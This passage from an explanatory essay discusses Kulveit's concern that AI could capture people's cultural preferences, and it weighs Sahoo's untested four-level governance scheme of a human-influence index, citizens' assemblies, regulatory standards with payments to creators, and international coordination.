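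The definition fits Kulveit's worry well, but it makes memetic capture hard to detect. We would expect audiences to be content whether AI had captured their preferences or satisfied them, so a survey of how happy people were could not distinguish the two. An experiment that varied recommendations at random could help to do so.

Sahoo's proposed remedy has four levels. The first is the index of human influence over culture. If any of its scores fell sharply within a year, the companies responsible would have to justify themselves to a regulator. At the second level, citizens' assemblies, drawn by lot with guaranteed places for cultural minorities, would set binding rules for new kinds of AI cultural products before companies could release them. At the third, regulators would turn those rules into standards, including sharing licensing revenue so that human creators could still earn a living.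 At the fourth, an international body would coordinate the rules between countries.

The payments to creators could keep human-made culture going while demand is weak, giving audiences a chance to return to it. The assemblies offer less certain protection. Their members would come from the same culture as everyone else, so if AI had already changed what people wanted, it would probably have changed what the members wanted too. Sahoo proposes starting before that happens and holding new assemblies every 18 months. Nobody has tried the scheme, and the paper supports it only with formal arguments.

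Sahoo also admits that an assembly might freely choose more AI-made culture. The plan would let that decision stand but keep the means to reverse it. But the index would count the result as a loss of human influence, even if every member had thought carefully about the choice and knew how their tastes had formed.
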